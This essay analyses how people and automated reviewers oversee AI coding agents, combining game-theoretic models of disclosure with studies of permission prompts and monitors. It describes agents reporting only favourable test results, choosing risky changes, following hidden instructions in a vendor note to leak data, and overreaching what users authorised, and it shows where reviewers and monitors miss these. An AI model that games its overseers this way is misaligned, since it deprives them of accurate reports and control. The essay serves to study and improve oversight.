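An overseer often has time to look at only one part of the record. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a listener in this position. A speaker wants her to accept a request, and the right decision depends on two facts that only he knows. He can claim anything about them without penalty, and she can check only one.

Suppose a software change has one score for how well it is tested and another for how easily the team could undo it. Each score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the change deserves approval if they add up to at least 1. If the overseer ignores the agent, she can check one score and approve if it is at least 1/2, but she will be wrong a quarter of the time. She does better if she lets the agent choose which score she checks and approves only if it is at least 2/3. The threshold has to be higher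 because the agent will always pick the better score. She is then wrong a sixth of the time, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better.

Their proof uses what they call the L-principle. It concerns one proposal that deserves approval and two that don't, each of which differs from the good one in a single fact. Under any rule, the chances of a mistake on the three add up to at least 1. The overseer can rely on at most one fact when approving the good proposal, and one of the bad proposals shares that fact. The agent behind that bad proposal can make the same claims and win approval too.

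Suppose that in the two-state example, each harmful proposal's fault is equally likely to be in either of two files, and the overseer can open only one. She will catch 15 of the 30 harmful proposals in every hundred and gain 0.1 per proposal. The L-principle implies that she can't gain more than this, whatever the agent tells her. She mustn't let the agent choose the file, because it would always show her the sound one. She also shouldn't open the same file every time, because training could then teach the agent to be careful only with that file.

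So letting the agent choose what the overseer checks is useful if a strength in one place makes up for a weakness in another, but not if every part has to be sound. Some cases fall in between. Suppose a change needs at least two of three safeguards, such as a backup, a rollback plan and a passing test, and every combination of present and missing safeguards is equally likely. The best rule is for the overseer to ask the agent to name two that are in place, then check one of those at random. This rule gives the wrong decision 3 times in 16 on average, while the best rule without randomness is wrong 4 times in 16.

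Glazer and Rubinstein also show that the overseer doesn't have to bind herself to the best rule, because there is an equilibrium in which following it is in her interest anyway. But there are also worse equilibria. In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) tested what people actually do.

In their experiment, 192 people at the University of Nottingham played 30 rounds as senders or receivers. The sender saw two cards with values from 1 to 9 and reported both values to the receiver, truthfully or not. The receiver then saw one of the cards and accepted or rejected the hand. The receiver earned a point for accepting a hand totaling at least 11 or rejecting a lower one, and the sender earned a point whenever the receiver accepted. The receiver chose which card to see in half of the sessions, and the sender chose in the other half.

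Receivers made the right decision 78.2% of the time when they chose which card to check and 76.7% when the sender chose, not a significant difference. Rejecting every hand would have been right 56.2% of the time. Receivers would have been right 84.8% of the time if they had checked the higher of the two claims and accepted only when it was true, the card was at least 7, and the sender had claimed a total of at least 11. This simple rule would have achieved more than 99% of the best possible score against these senders.

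Receivers checked the higher claim only 65% of the time. A sender with a 3 and a 4 has to invent a high card to claim a good hand, so checking the lower claim can miss the lie. Receivers also tended to accept a hand once the claim they checked proved true, even if the card was low. An overseer who confirms one minor statement in a summary and then trusts the rest would make a similar mistake.

### How often people approve and how often they look

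Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They aren't necessarily careless. If 99% of requests were safe and the payoffs were the same as in the two-state example, approving everything would gain an average of 0.95 per request, and knowing which requests were safe would gain 0.99. Inspecting a request would therefore be worth at most 0.04, so a sensible overseer might approve nearly everything without looking.

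A controlled test gives more direct evidence of how closely people read permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the two-state example, an overseer who approved every safe proposal and caught 13.6% of the harmful ones would lose 0.34 per proposal, compared with 0.5 if she approved everything. She would have to catch about 42% of the harmful ones to break even.

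Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most of these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake could not damage their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The test measured whether people noticed a bad command when the command itself gave them enough information to refuse it. It did not measure whether they could resist a slanted description of one. A person who overlooks an obviously dangerous command seems unlikely to notice a subtly slanted summary, but that would need a separate test.

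Users behave differently when Claude presents a plan for a whole task. They reject 39% of these plans, which suggests that they read them and think about them. The figure doesn't show how well users spot dangers, because they probably reject some plans only because they prefer another approach. Since a plan is the agent's own description of what it will do, users seem to give most of their attention to that description and much less to what the agent is about to run.

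Many users also avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or turned off prompts for shell commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The test gives little reason to expect such reviews to work if the important request arrives after fifty routine ones.

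Practitioners describe their own checking somewhat more favourably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, and respondents may well be less careful in practice.

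The answers also suggest that people ration their attention. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible if risky requests look risky, but if an agent describes a deletion as routine cleanup, the overseer may not look at the command at all.

Deadlines weaken even this selective attention. One interviewee had three hours to deliver a piece of work and reported reading nothing. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference, since they may only show that someone was tired or in a hurry. The same caution applies to training, because a developer who rewards an agent for each approval gives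 a reflexive click at the end of a long session as much weight as a considered decision at the start.

Rules set in advance are an alternative to constant prompts, but people may not use them well. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Those who could write standing rules mostly chose "ask", which put the decisions off until the agent was running. Their rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. In most cases of overreach, a person had explicitly approved the action.

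### What the prompt shows

Paying attention to an approval prompt helps only if the prompt is informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, including security flaws as well as actual losses. User review was part of the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative; some reports fell into both groups. People tend to report failures, so we can't use these numbers to estimate how often review works.

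The uninformative prompts usually showed a command but not its effects. "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code the script contains. As with Grigorev's "terraform destroy", an overseer could read the command correctly and still know almost nothing about what she was approving. In terms of the inspection model, the prompt shows her only the part of the record that takes little effort to check, and she has to investigate the harder part herself.

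Zhong and colleagues propose letting the command run and reviewing its effects afterwards. Their system holds all changes to files in a temporary area until the user accepts them. She sees a list of what the agent created, modified, renamed or deleted, and can discard all the changes. This makes inspection easier and more accurate, and she has to do it only once per session. But it works only for actions that the software can hold back. Discarding changes can't undo the reading of a password, so the system requires her permission before it allows access to sensitive files. It also would not have saved a database in the cloud.

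Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the contents of a prompt matter. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the action are both permitted, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

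The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four interfaces, and each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. The first interface showed only a short description of the action, and the second added its exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a full chronological log. The fourth combined the same facts into a statement of consequences, linked to the supporting events. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer had to judge whether this broke the instructions.

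The last column of the table applies the approval rates to the two-state example.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Gain per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | −0.02 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 0.11 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 0.22 |
| Linked consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 0.31 |

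Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The effect of the last step, which only rearranged that information, is less certain. After adjusting for differences between reviewers and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the linked statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log. The 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the statement may have made no difference. Only 20 people used each interface, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

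Reviewers spent about five seconds less on the linked statement than on the log, but twice as long as on the short description. Someone with 100 requests a day would spend roughly 55 minutes reviewing linked statements, compared with 27 for short descriptions. Reviewers with more information also approved slightly fewer safe requests, 103 out of 120 with the linked statement and 110 with the short description. This difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, it matters when harmful requests are rare. With the payoffs of the two-state example, the short description would be the better choice if fewer than about 4.5% of requests were harmful, even before counting the reviewer's time. More serious harm would lower that threshold. If the loss were 100 instead of 4, the linked statement would be better as long as at least 1 request in 500 was harmful.

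People might also behave differently when harmful requests are rare. These volunteers made 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, and half of the requests were unsafe, so they had good reason to stay alert. Over a working day with one bad request in a thousand, reviewers might stop reading the linked statement, just as Anthropic's testers seem to have stopped reading commands.

When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the statement did no better than the log, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

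The statements in this experiment were always correct. In real use, they would come from a monitor that tracks files and never reads the agent's account. In a separate test, that monitor failed to identify 13 of 120 violations. It missed seven and reported the other six as unknown. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong statement could make reviewers less careful, and they have not yet tested whether reviewers would notice one.

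## How the right to describe a proposal changes what is proposed

Even a prompt that lists every consequence covers only the action the agent chose to propose, usually from several options. If the agent can decide which test results to report, it may pick the option most likely to produce an impressive result over the one most likely to work. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2018) studies how the freedom to decide what to report affects which option is chosen.

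In their model, an agent picks a project, and an observer can't see which one. With probability q, the agent then receives proof of exactly how the project turned out, which it can show or hide. As in Dye's model, an agent without proof can't show that it has none. The observer estimates the outcome from what she has seen, and in the simplest case the agent wants only to make her estimate as high as possible.

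### A certain 4 or an even chance of 6

In the main example, one project yields 4 for certain. The other yields 0 or 6 with equal probability, which averages 3. Suppose the observer expects the agent to pick the certain project. If the agent shows her nothing, she assumes that it received no proof and estimates the yield at 4.

The agent can now secretly switch to the gamble. If it receives proof of a 6, it shows the proof and her estimate rises to 6. If it receives proof of a 0, it stays silent and her estimate remains 4. Its average payoff is

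(1 − q) × 4 + q × (½ × 4 + ½ × 6) = 4 + q.

This is more than 4, so the agent would switch, and choosing the certain project can't be an equilibrium.

Once the observer expects the gamble, she treats silence as a bad sign. If q is ½, the agent shows a 6 a quarter of the time, and her estimate after silence is 2. Her estimates average 3, the gamble's true expected value. Returning to the certain project wouldn't help the agent, because it could prove the 4 only half the time and her estimate would be 2 otherwise, which also averages 3.

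For any q up to ½, choosing the gamble is the only equilibrium. The agent gets 3 instead of 4, and it bears the loss itself because the observer's estimates are right on average. It would like to promise to pick the certain project, but the observer would have no reason to believe that promise. The loss shrinks when proof is more common, because the agent can then more easily prove that it picked the certain project. At q = 0.9, the agent gambles only 20% of the time and gets 3.8 on average.

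The agent would behave differently if it had no control over disclosure. Suppose the observer sees the result with probability q, whether it is good or bad. If she expects the certain project, switching to the gamble gives the agent only 4 − q on average, because she sees the zeros as often as the sixes. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that the agent then always chooses a project with the highest average outcome, even if the observer is more likely to see the results of some projects than others. A neutral summary is one way to get close to this benchmark.

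### How bad the choice can get

An agent that can hide failures is protected from very bad outcomes. A better outcome raises its payoff, but once an outcome is below what the observer would estimate if the agent stayed silent, a still worse one doesn't lower that payoff. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, an agent choosing between two projects with the same average outcome never picks the safer one if the other is clearly riskier. It will also accept a somewhat lower average to get more risk.

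The agent still gets at least half of the best attainable payoff. Let F be the average outcome of the project it chooses, G the average outcome of the best project, and s the observer's estimate after silence. When proof arrives, the agent gets the outcome or s, whichever is larger. The chosen project is then worth at most F + s on average, and the best project would have been worth at least G. Since the agent preferred its own choice, F + s must be at least G. Silence never raises the observer's estimate, so s is at most F, and F is therefore at least half of G.

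The agent can end up choosing a project whose average payoff is only slightly more than half that of the best one available. Suppose one project yields 100 with a probability of 1% and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1, and another always yields 1.98. If proof arrives only 1% of the time, there is an equilibrium in which the agent picks the first project.

The guarantee of one half assumes that no outcome is worse than 0. If the best project averages 4 but the worst possible outcome is −100, the same reasoning guarantees only that the agent's choice averages at least −48. A coding agent with access to a production database can do damage on this scale, so the bound gives its overseer little assurance.

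The distortion reverses if only a challenger, who wants the observer's estimate to be low, can receive proof. Suppose the agent can have 1 for certain or an even chance of 0 and 100, and the observer expects it to take the certain 1. A challenger who always has proof would show the observer a 0 but hide a 100, so the agent can only lose by gambling and takes the 1, even though the gamble averages 50. This example also has a better equilibrium, but the agent isn't guaranteed half of the best payoff, or any other fixed share.

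If both the agent and the challenger can receive proof, the agent takes too much risk when it is more likely than the challenger to have proof, and too little when it is less likely. When they are equally likely to have it, the agent chooses efficiently, because the successes the challenger could hide balance the failures the agent could hide. In the first example, if the challenger has proof with probability r, switching to the gamble gives the agent 4 + q − 2r. A challenger half as likely as the agent to have proof is therefore enough to keep the certain project in equilibrium there, but other sets of projects may require equal access to proof.

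### An agent that tests before it asks

Suppose a coding agent could speed up a service with a modest, well-understood change or with a rewrite that might do far better or achieve nothing. It picks one, tries it in a test environment and asks for approval. The test sometimes crashes or runs out of time before giving a clear result. When the agent does get a result for the rewrite, it reports the benchmark if it is good and omits it if it is bad. As long as reviewers don't find a missing benchmark suspicious, training on approval will favour choosing the rewrite and reporting selectively.

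The model fits this setting only loosely, in several ways. Its agent gains from every increase in the observer's estimate, while an overseer only approves or rejects. If she has a fixed threshold of 0.7, as in the graded example, and the agent knows it, the agent may even have an incentive to be cautious. For example, one change might be sure to have quality 0.71, while another is equally likely to have quality 0.5 or 1. If the overseer saw every result, she would gain 0.01 from the first and 0.15 on average from the second. The agent would still prefer the first because she always approves it.

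The original incentive returns if the agent can't predict her threshold. Suppose that, as far as it knows, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Its chance of approval then equals her estimate of the quality, so the first example applies with every outcome divided by ten. If proof arrives half the time, the agent picks the gamble and is approved 30% of the time, compared with 40% if it could commit to the certain change. Her average gain, measured as quality minus threshold, falls from 0.08 to 0.06. If she always saw how the gamble turned out, she could reject the failures and would gain 0.09 on average, so her loss comes from the hidden results rather than the risk.

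Evidence in the model also arrives by chance, whereas an AI agent can usually decide what to test and how often. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) lets a seller choose both the test and what to disclose. It finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate, and that a higher certification standard could make the outcome more efficient. *The Effect of Voluntary Disclosure on Investment Inefficiency* (Guttman and Meng, 2021) lets a manager pay to improve the chance of getting evidence. The manager spends too much on it because they can hide bad results.

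If tests require no time or resources, the problem largely disappears, because the agent's best strategy is to test everything, so the overseer can treat a missing result as a failure. Requiring test results in a fixed template has the same effect.

Test results are also imprecise. If an observer were certain that a project would yield 4, she would dismiss a report of 6 as a measurement error, and the agent would gain nothing by gambling. Ben-Porath and colleagues find that small errors make little difference if every project has the same range of possible outcomes. That assumption is more realistic here, since overseers are rarely certain how a software change will turn out.

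The agent also has a reason to favor changes that are easier to test. Suppose a security fix is certain to be worth 4 but no benchmark can show its value, while a speed-up is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2 and always produces a test result. If the overseer expects the speed-up and the agent reports no result, she assumes the change is worth 0. An agent that cares only about her estimate then gets 0 for the security fix and an average of 1 for the speed-up, so it keeps choosing the speed-up.

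Agents may also favor difficult goals too much. Suppose one change has a 90% chance of achieving an easy goal and a 10% chance of achieving a hard one, while another has chances of 60% and 40%. Each achieves one goal on average. If the agent can prove each result half the time, it picks the second change. The observer then puts the chance of success at 43% when she sees no result for the easy goal and 25% when she sees none for the hard one, so proving success on the hard goal raises her estimate more. The agent would still pick the second change if its chance of achieving the hard goal were only 35%, although the first would then achieve more goals on average.

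### What accuracy checks miss

In the first example with q = ½, the agent truthfully reports a 6 a quarter of the time and otherwise reports nothing. An auditor who compared every statement with the record would find no errors, yet the average outcome has fallen from 4 to 3. The mismatch score that Gong and colleagues used on pull requests would also miss this loss, because the descriptions match the code. Even an auditor who found the hidden failures in the test log would not learn that the agent had passed over a better option.

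Preventing an agent from making false statements may add to the pressure on what it chooses to propose. *Information versus Investment* (2022) estimates a model of company managers who can misreport earnings or distort their real investments. In a simulation, disclosure rules strict enough to end misreporting gave managers an incentive to distort investment instead. Rules stricter than the estimated current level would still be better under the same model, so this is not an argument against checking accuracy. An overseer who checks accuracy also needs to track how approved changes turn out and ask what alternatives the agent considered.

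### Whether caring about the outcome is enough

An agent that cares about the quality of its work, and not only about approval, has a reason to choose the better project. Ben-Porath and colleagues include this by giving the true outcome a weight w in the agent's payoff:

payoff = w × true outcome + (1 − w) × observer's estimate.

In the first example with q = ½, a weight of ⅓ is enough to make the agent always pick the certain 4. At a weight of 0.2, it gambles 40% of the time. If the certain project yielded 3.1 instead of 4, the agent would need a weight of about 0.88 to stick with it, even though gambling would yield only 0.1 less on average. Concern for the outcome therefore prevents large expected losses more easily than small ones.

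For any set of projects and any value of q, the agent gets at least a share (1 + √w)/2 of the best attainable payoff. If some projects are easier to prove than others, the guaranteed share is only w. Both limits again assume that no outcome is below 0.

| Weight on the true outcome | Worst case, all projects equally easy to prove | Worst case, some easier to prove |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
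| 0.01 | 55% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 50% |

These are worst cases, and they improve steadily as the weight on the true outcome rises, but the payoff in a particular situation may not. When the agent randomizes between projects, more weight can lower its equilibrium payoff.

The objection is much stronger if the agent knows how good its options are before it chooses. *Investment Decisions, Voluntary Disclosure, Myopia, and Bounded Inefficiency* (Guttman, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) models a manager who knows the value of two projects but can prove the value of only one of them in the short term. Each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the manager cares only about the short-term share price, there is an equilibrium in which she always picks the provable project, and the firm loses 25% of the value it could have had. If she gives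 the true value any weight, the loss is at most 2.27%.

A small weight has such a large effect because a manager who plans to stay silent gets the same share price whichever project she picks, so even slight concern for the true value leads her to pick the better one. Investors therefore value a silent firm more highly, at about 0.55 or more. She chooses badly only when both projects are worth more than this valuation and the provable one is worse. Guttman and colleagues prove that if she cares at all about the true value, the loss never exceeds 50%, whatever the distribution of values.

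An AI agent is in a similar position if it can abandon a failed attempt. In the first example, it could try the gamble, keep a proven 6, and return to the certain 4 if the test showed a 0 or gave no result. With q = ½, the actual value of this strategy averages 4.5. An agent that cared even slightly about the outcome would use it, but one that cared only about the observer's estimate would have no reason to go back after a failure. The original model fits better when switching is difficult, for example because the agent has spent most of its time or budget on the rewrite.

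How much weight an AI agent gives to outcomes depends on its training. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that rewarding a manager only for the final outcome would remove the distortion, but managers need some pay before it is known. A model doesn't need to be paid, but its developer may not want to wait months to find out whether an approved change held up. If the developer rewards approval in the meantime, the incentive to gamble returns.

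## Summaries written by a neutral party

A neutral summarizer is a person, model or program that describes the agent's proposal and gains nothing from its approval or rejection. If another party writes the summary and reports bad results as readily as good ones, the agent no longer has an incentive to gamble. However, a summary written by another party may still depend on the agent.

An independent summarizer must meet four conditions. It must gain nothing from approval, work from the record instead of the agent's account, and not make the same mistakes as the agent. The agent must also be unable to choose or influence it.

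A developer can accidentally give a summarizer a stake in approval. If the developer trains it on whether tasks went ahead and users seemed satisfied, it gains from approvals just as the agent does, and training will push it towards calling everything safe. Penalizing it only for missed dangers will make it call everything harmful. Either way, the overseer in the two-state example learns nothing from the summaries and rejects every proposal. A summarizer with no stake can still be inaccurate, as were the models that made product reviews sound more favorable even though they had no stake in sales.

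### How truthful the summarizer has to be

Suppose the summarizer reports truthfully with probability x and otherwise calls the proposal safe whatever the facts. In the two-state example, it labels all the safe proposals "safe", along with a share 1 − x of the harmful ones. After reading "safe", the overseer's belief that a proposal is safe is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3(1 − x)).

This reaches her 80% threshold when x is 5/12, or about 0.42. For higher x, her best choice is to approve every proposal the summarizer calls safe, and her gain per proposal is 0.7 − 1.2(1 − x).

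| Probability of a truthful report | Share called safe | Belief after "safe" | Overseer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 100% | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 73% | 96% | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 76% | 92% | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 82% | 85% | 0.22 |
| 0.42 | 87.5% | 80% | 0 |

Below 0.42 she should ignore the label and reject. If she trusted it anyway at x = 0.2, she would lose 0.26 per proposal.

The same 5/12 came up earlier for an agent only partly bound to its policy, but the overseer gained nothing in that case because the agent designed the report. In the model of Lipnowski and colleagues, the sender decides what the institution will report when nobody interferes. An agent with that power would commission a report that calls some harmful proposals safe, which would keep the overseer at exactly 80%. With x = 0.9, she gains 0.58 per proposal if she wrote the summarizer's instructions and nothing if the agent did.

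The agent also gains from influencing a summarizer that the overseer designed, but only up to a point. As x falls from 1 to 5/12, the agent's approval rate rises from 70% to 87.5%. If x falls further, the rate drops to zero. Lipnowski and colleagues call such a drop a collapse of trust, and prove that one occurs, for some starting belief, whenever the sender benefits at all from commitment. The overseer's gain declines steadily as x falls, so she gets no sudden warning that the summarizer is becoming unreliable.

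In the paper's central bank example, weaker credibility helped the firm that read the bank's reports. This can't happen in the two-state example. There, an agent fully committed to its best policy already admits outright that some proposals are harmful, so the overseer's suspicion can't make its bad news more informative. The fully credible bank's bad news was vague. It left the firm believing there was a 25% chance that the economy was good, which was just enough for a small investment. The bank therefore still had more bad news to reveal when the firm had reason to doubt it. An overseer who can choose a limited trial might benefit in the same way, but only if the agent designs the reports. If the overseer designs them herself, as in the table, she always does better with a more independent summarizer.

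### A neutral party that has only the agent's word

Some summarizers only condense what the agent has written. In the two-state example, even an honest summarizer of this kind gives the overseer no protection, because a favorable summary is no better evidence than the agent's own unchecked claim.

In *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, Corrao and Dai (2023) prove a more general result for senders who care only about what the receiver does. If such a sender would gain more by committing to a policy than through cheap talk, a mediator that follows a fixed rule but can't verify what the sender tells it can't deliver the full gain from commitment. That requires a mediator that can check the facts.

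A neutral party can help more if the agent's interests partly match the overseer's. In the earlier server example, the right share of servers equals the quality of the change, and the agent wants a larger share. At a bias of 0.25, direct reports are useless and leave an average squared error of 0.083. In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) work out how much a mediator could improve on this and find that the mediator has to add noise.

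Under one rule that achieves the best result, the agent tells the mediator whether the quality is above or below 1/6. If it is below, the mediator recommends a share of 0.25. If it is above, the mediator recommends 0.58 nine times out of ten and 0.25 otherwise. The overseer can't do better than follow these recommendations, and her error falls to 0.063.

The noise gives the agent a reason to admit that a change is poor. For a change of quality 0.1, the agent's ideal share is 0.35. If the mediator passed on every report unchanged and the overseer believed it, admitting the low quality would get the agent a share of 0.08, so it would claim "above" and get 0.58. With the noise, some good changes also get the lower recommendation, so the overseer responds to that recommendation with 0.25. This is closer to the agent's ideal than 0.58, so the agent tells the truth. A mediator that only relays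 or censors reports adds nothing, because the agent could do that itself.

*Noisy talk* (2007) shows that communication with the right amount of random error does as well as the best possible communication device. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives Goltsman and colleagues' formula for the smallest error a mediator can achieve, b(1 − b)/3 for a bias b of up to 0.5. The next table compares this error with the errors under direct reports and under a binding arbitrator, whose best rule is to let the agent choose any share up to 1 − b.

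| Agent's bias | Direct report | Best mediator | Best arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0023 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.029 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The mediator is most useful at a bias of 0.25 and adds almost nothing when the agent's and overseer's interests are close. Below a bias of 0.125, the overseer can do as well without a mediator by talking to the agent over two rounds. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) cites laboratory work by Blume, Lai and Lim in which mediation made senders' messages more revealing and raised receivers' payoffs.

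These results require the mediator to keep to its rule, which is easy for a program with a random number generator but not for a mediator that makes its own choices. A mediator that shared the overseer's goals would tell her everything it had heard, so the agent would in effect be talking to her directly. Ivanov (2010), in *Communication via a strategic mediator*, proves that there is always a self-interested mediator who does as well for the receiver as the best fixed rule. Mechtenberg and Münster (2012), in *A strategic mediator who is biased in the same direction*, explain that in Ivanov's analysis this mediator's bias is opposite to the sender's, and that an unbiased mediator is no better than direct talk.

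Mechtenberg and Münster add that even a mediator with a stronger bias than the agent's can help. In one version of their model, quality has four levels, the agent wants quality overstated by 0.6 of a level, and the mediator has a 90% chance of being unbiased and a 10% chance of exaggerating more than the agent would. By their formula, the overseer's squared error is 0.2, compared with 0.5 under direct talk. The agent hesitates to exaggerate because the mediator might push the report beyond what the agent wants. Kosenko (2020), in *Mediated Persuasion*, similarly finds that a receiver can gain from a mediator that wants more disclosure than the sender but less than full disclosure.

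Adding more intermediaries is not an easy solution. Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013), in *Hierarchical cheap talk*, study chains of self-interested intermediaries, which resemble a coding agent passing on what its sub-agents told it. If nobody in the chain randomizes, intermediaries can't improve on direct communication. By contrast, a single truthful summarizer that could determine a change's quality from the record would eliminate the overseer's error, however biased the agent is and without any noise.

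### A reviewer that never reads the agent's prose

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes an automated reviewer that decides whether the agent's riskier actions may run. The reviewer, a language model called Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, meaning the commands the agent proposes to run and their inputs. Software removes the agent's prose, including the descriptions attached to its commands, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the output of tools, mainly because a file or web page might contain instructions meant to hijack a model that reads it.

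When Anthropic also showed the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool outputs, the reviewer got worse at catching overreach, where an agent does more than the user authorized. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. However, it reports the effect of both additions together, so the result doesn't show how much of the decline came from the agent's messages. A reviewer that saw only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

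The chosen design also loses information. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the identifier or invented it. In Grigorev's case, the reviewer would have seen his instruction to delete only the duplicates, followed by "terraform destroy". That would have been a good reason to block the command, even though the reviewer could not have read the list of what Terraform would delete.

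The reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking, and the model then reasons at length about whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and measured misses on 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out private data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreach missed | Data leaks missed |
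|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The test included only 52 cases of overreach, so the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. At the measured rates, the overseer in the two-state example would gain 0.49 per proposal from the full system and 0.56 from the fast filter alone. But the second stage is worth having if fewer than about 16% of requests are harmful, which is surely true of ordinary coding.

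In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not authorized the agent to overwrite the project's history. Removing the agent's prose can't prevent this mistake, because the ambiguous words are the user's. Despite these misses, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would make an automated check the default in most of its Claude apps on several paid plans.

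A person or model can also make the decision from a description written by a program. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 98% of bad requests when trusted software wrote the description and 30% when the agent did, but with the software's description they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled bad ones. The linked statement of consequences in Hossain and colleagues' experiment was a similar kind of text. A program that builds its description from the action itself has no stake in whether the action is approved, and the agent can't persuade it. But it can report only the properties its developers thought to include, and it has no access to the agent's reasons for acting.

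### Mistakes that two models share

An agent that misunderstands what a command will delete may unintentionally describe the command wrongly. A summarizer built on a similar model could make the same mistake, and the matching descriptions would make the overseer more confident in a false account.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how often two models will both accept a false claim. If their individual error rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

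p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims, they will both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and 5% of the time if their errors overlap completely. In the two-state example, if a reviewer wrongly calls 20% of harmful proposals safe, relying on that reviewer alone gives the overseer a gain of 0.46. If she adds a second reviewer with the same error rate and approves only when both say "safe", her gain rises to 0.65 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.58 if the correlation is 0.36.

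Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge fixed sets of true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. The average correlation between two models' errors was lower when the models came from different families (0.26) than when they came from the same family. But both models were wrong almost as often, on 8.9% of false claims compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another type of classifier, the rate was slightly higher for different-family pairs (8.9%) than for same-family pairs (8.4%). Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. An overseer should therefore care more about a summarizer's accuracy than about whether it comes from a different developer. Gorbett and colleagues caution that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output instead of a fixed claim.

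They also suggest a check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. An overseer could ask two models whether a command deletes only the duplicates and, separately, whether it deletes anything else. If both models answer yes to both, they share at least one mistake. This kind of check exposed 30% to 78% of shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the data. It can't expose a mistake that both models make consistently.

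A larger panel helps less than its size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine model judges. A standard formula converts k judges with an average correlation r into k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes, so the nine judges count as 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as fewer than 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, but if their errors had been independent, this would almost never have happened.

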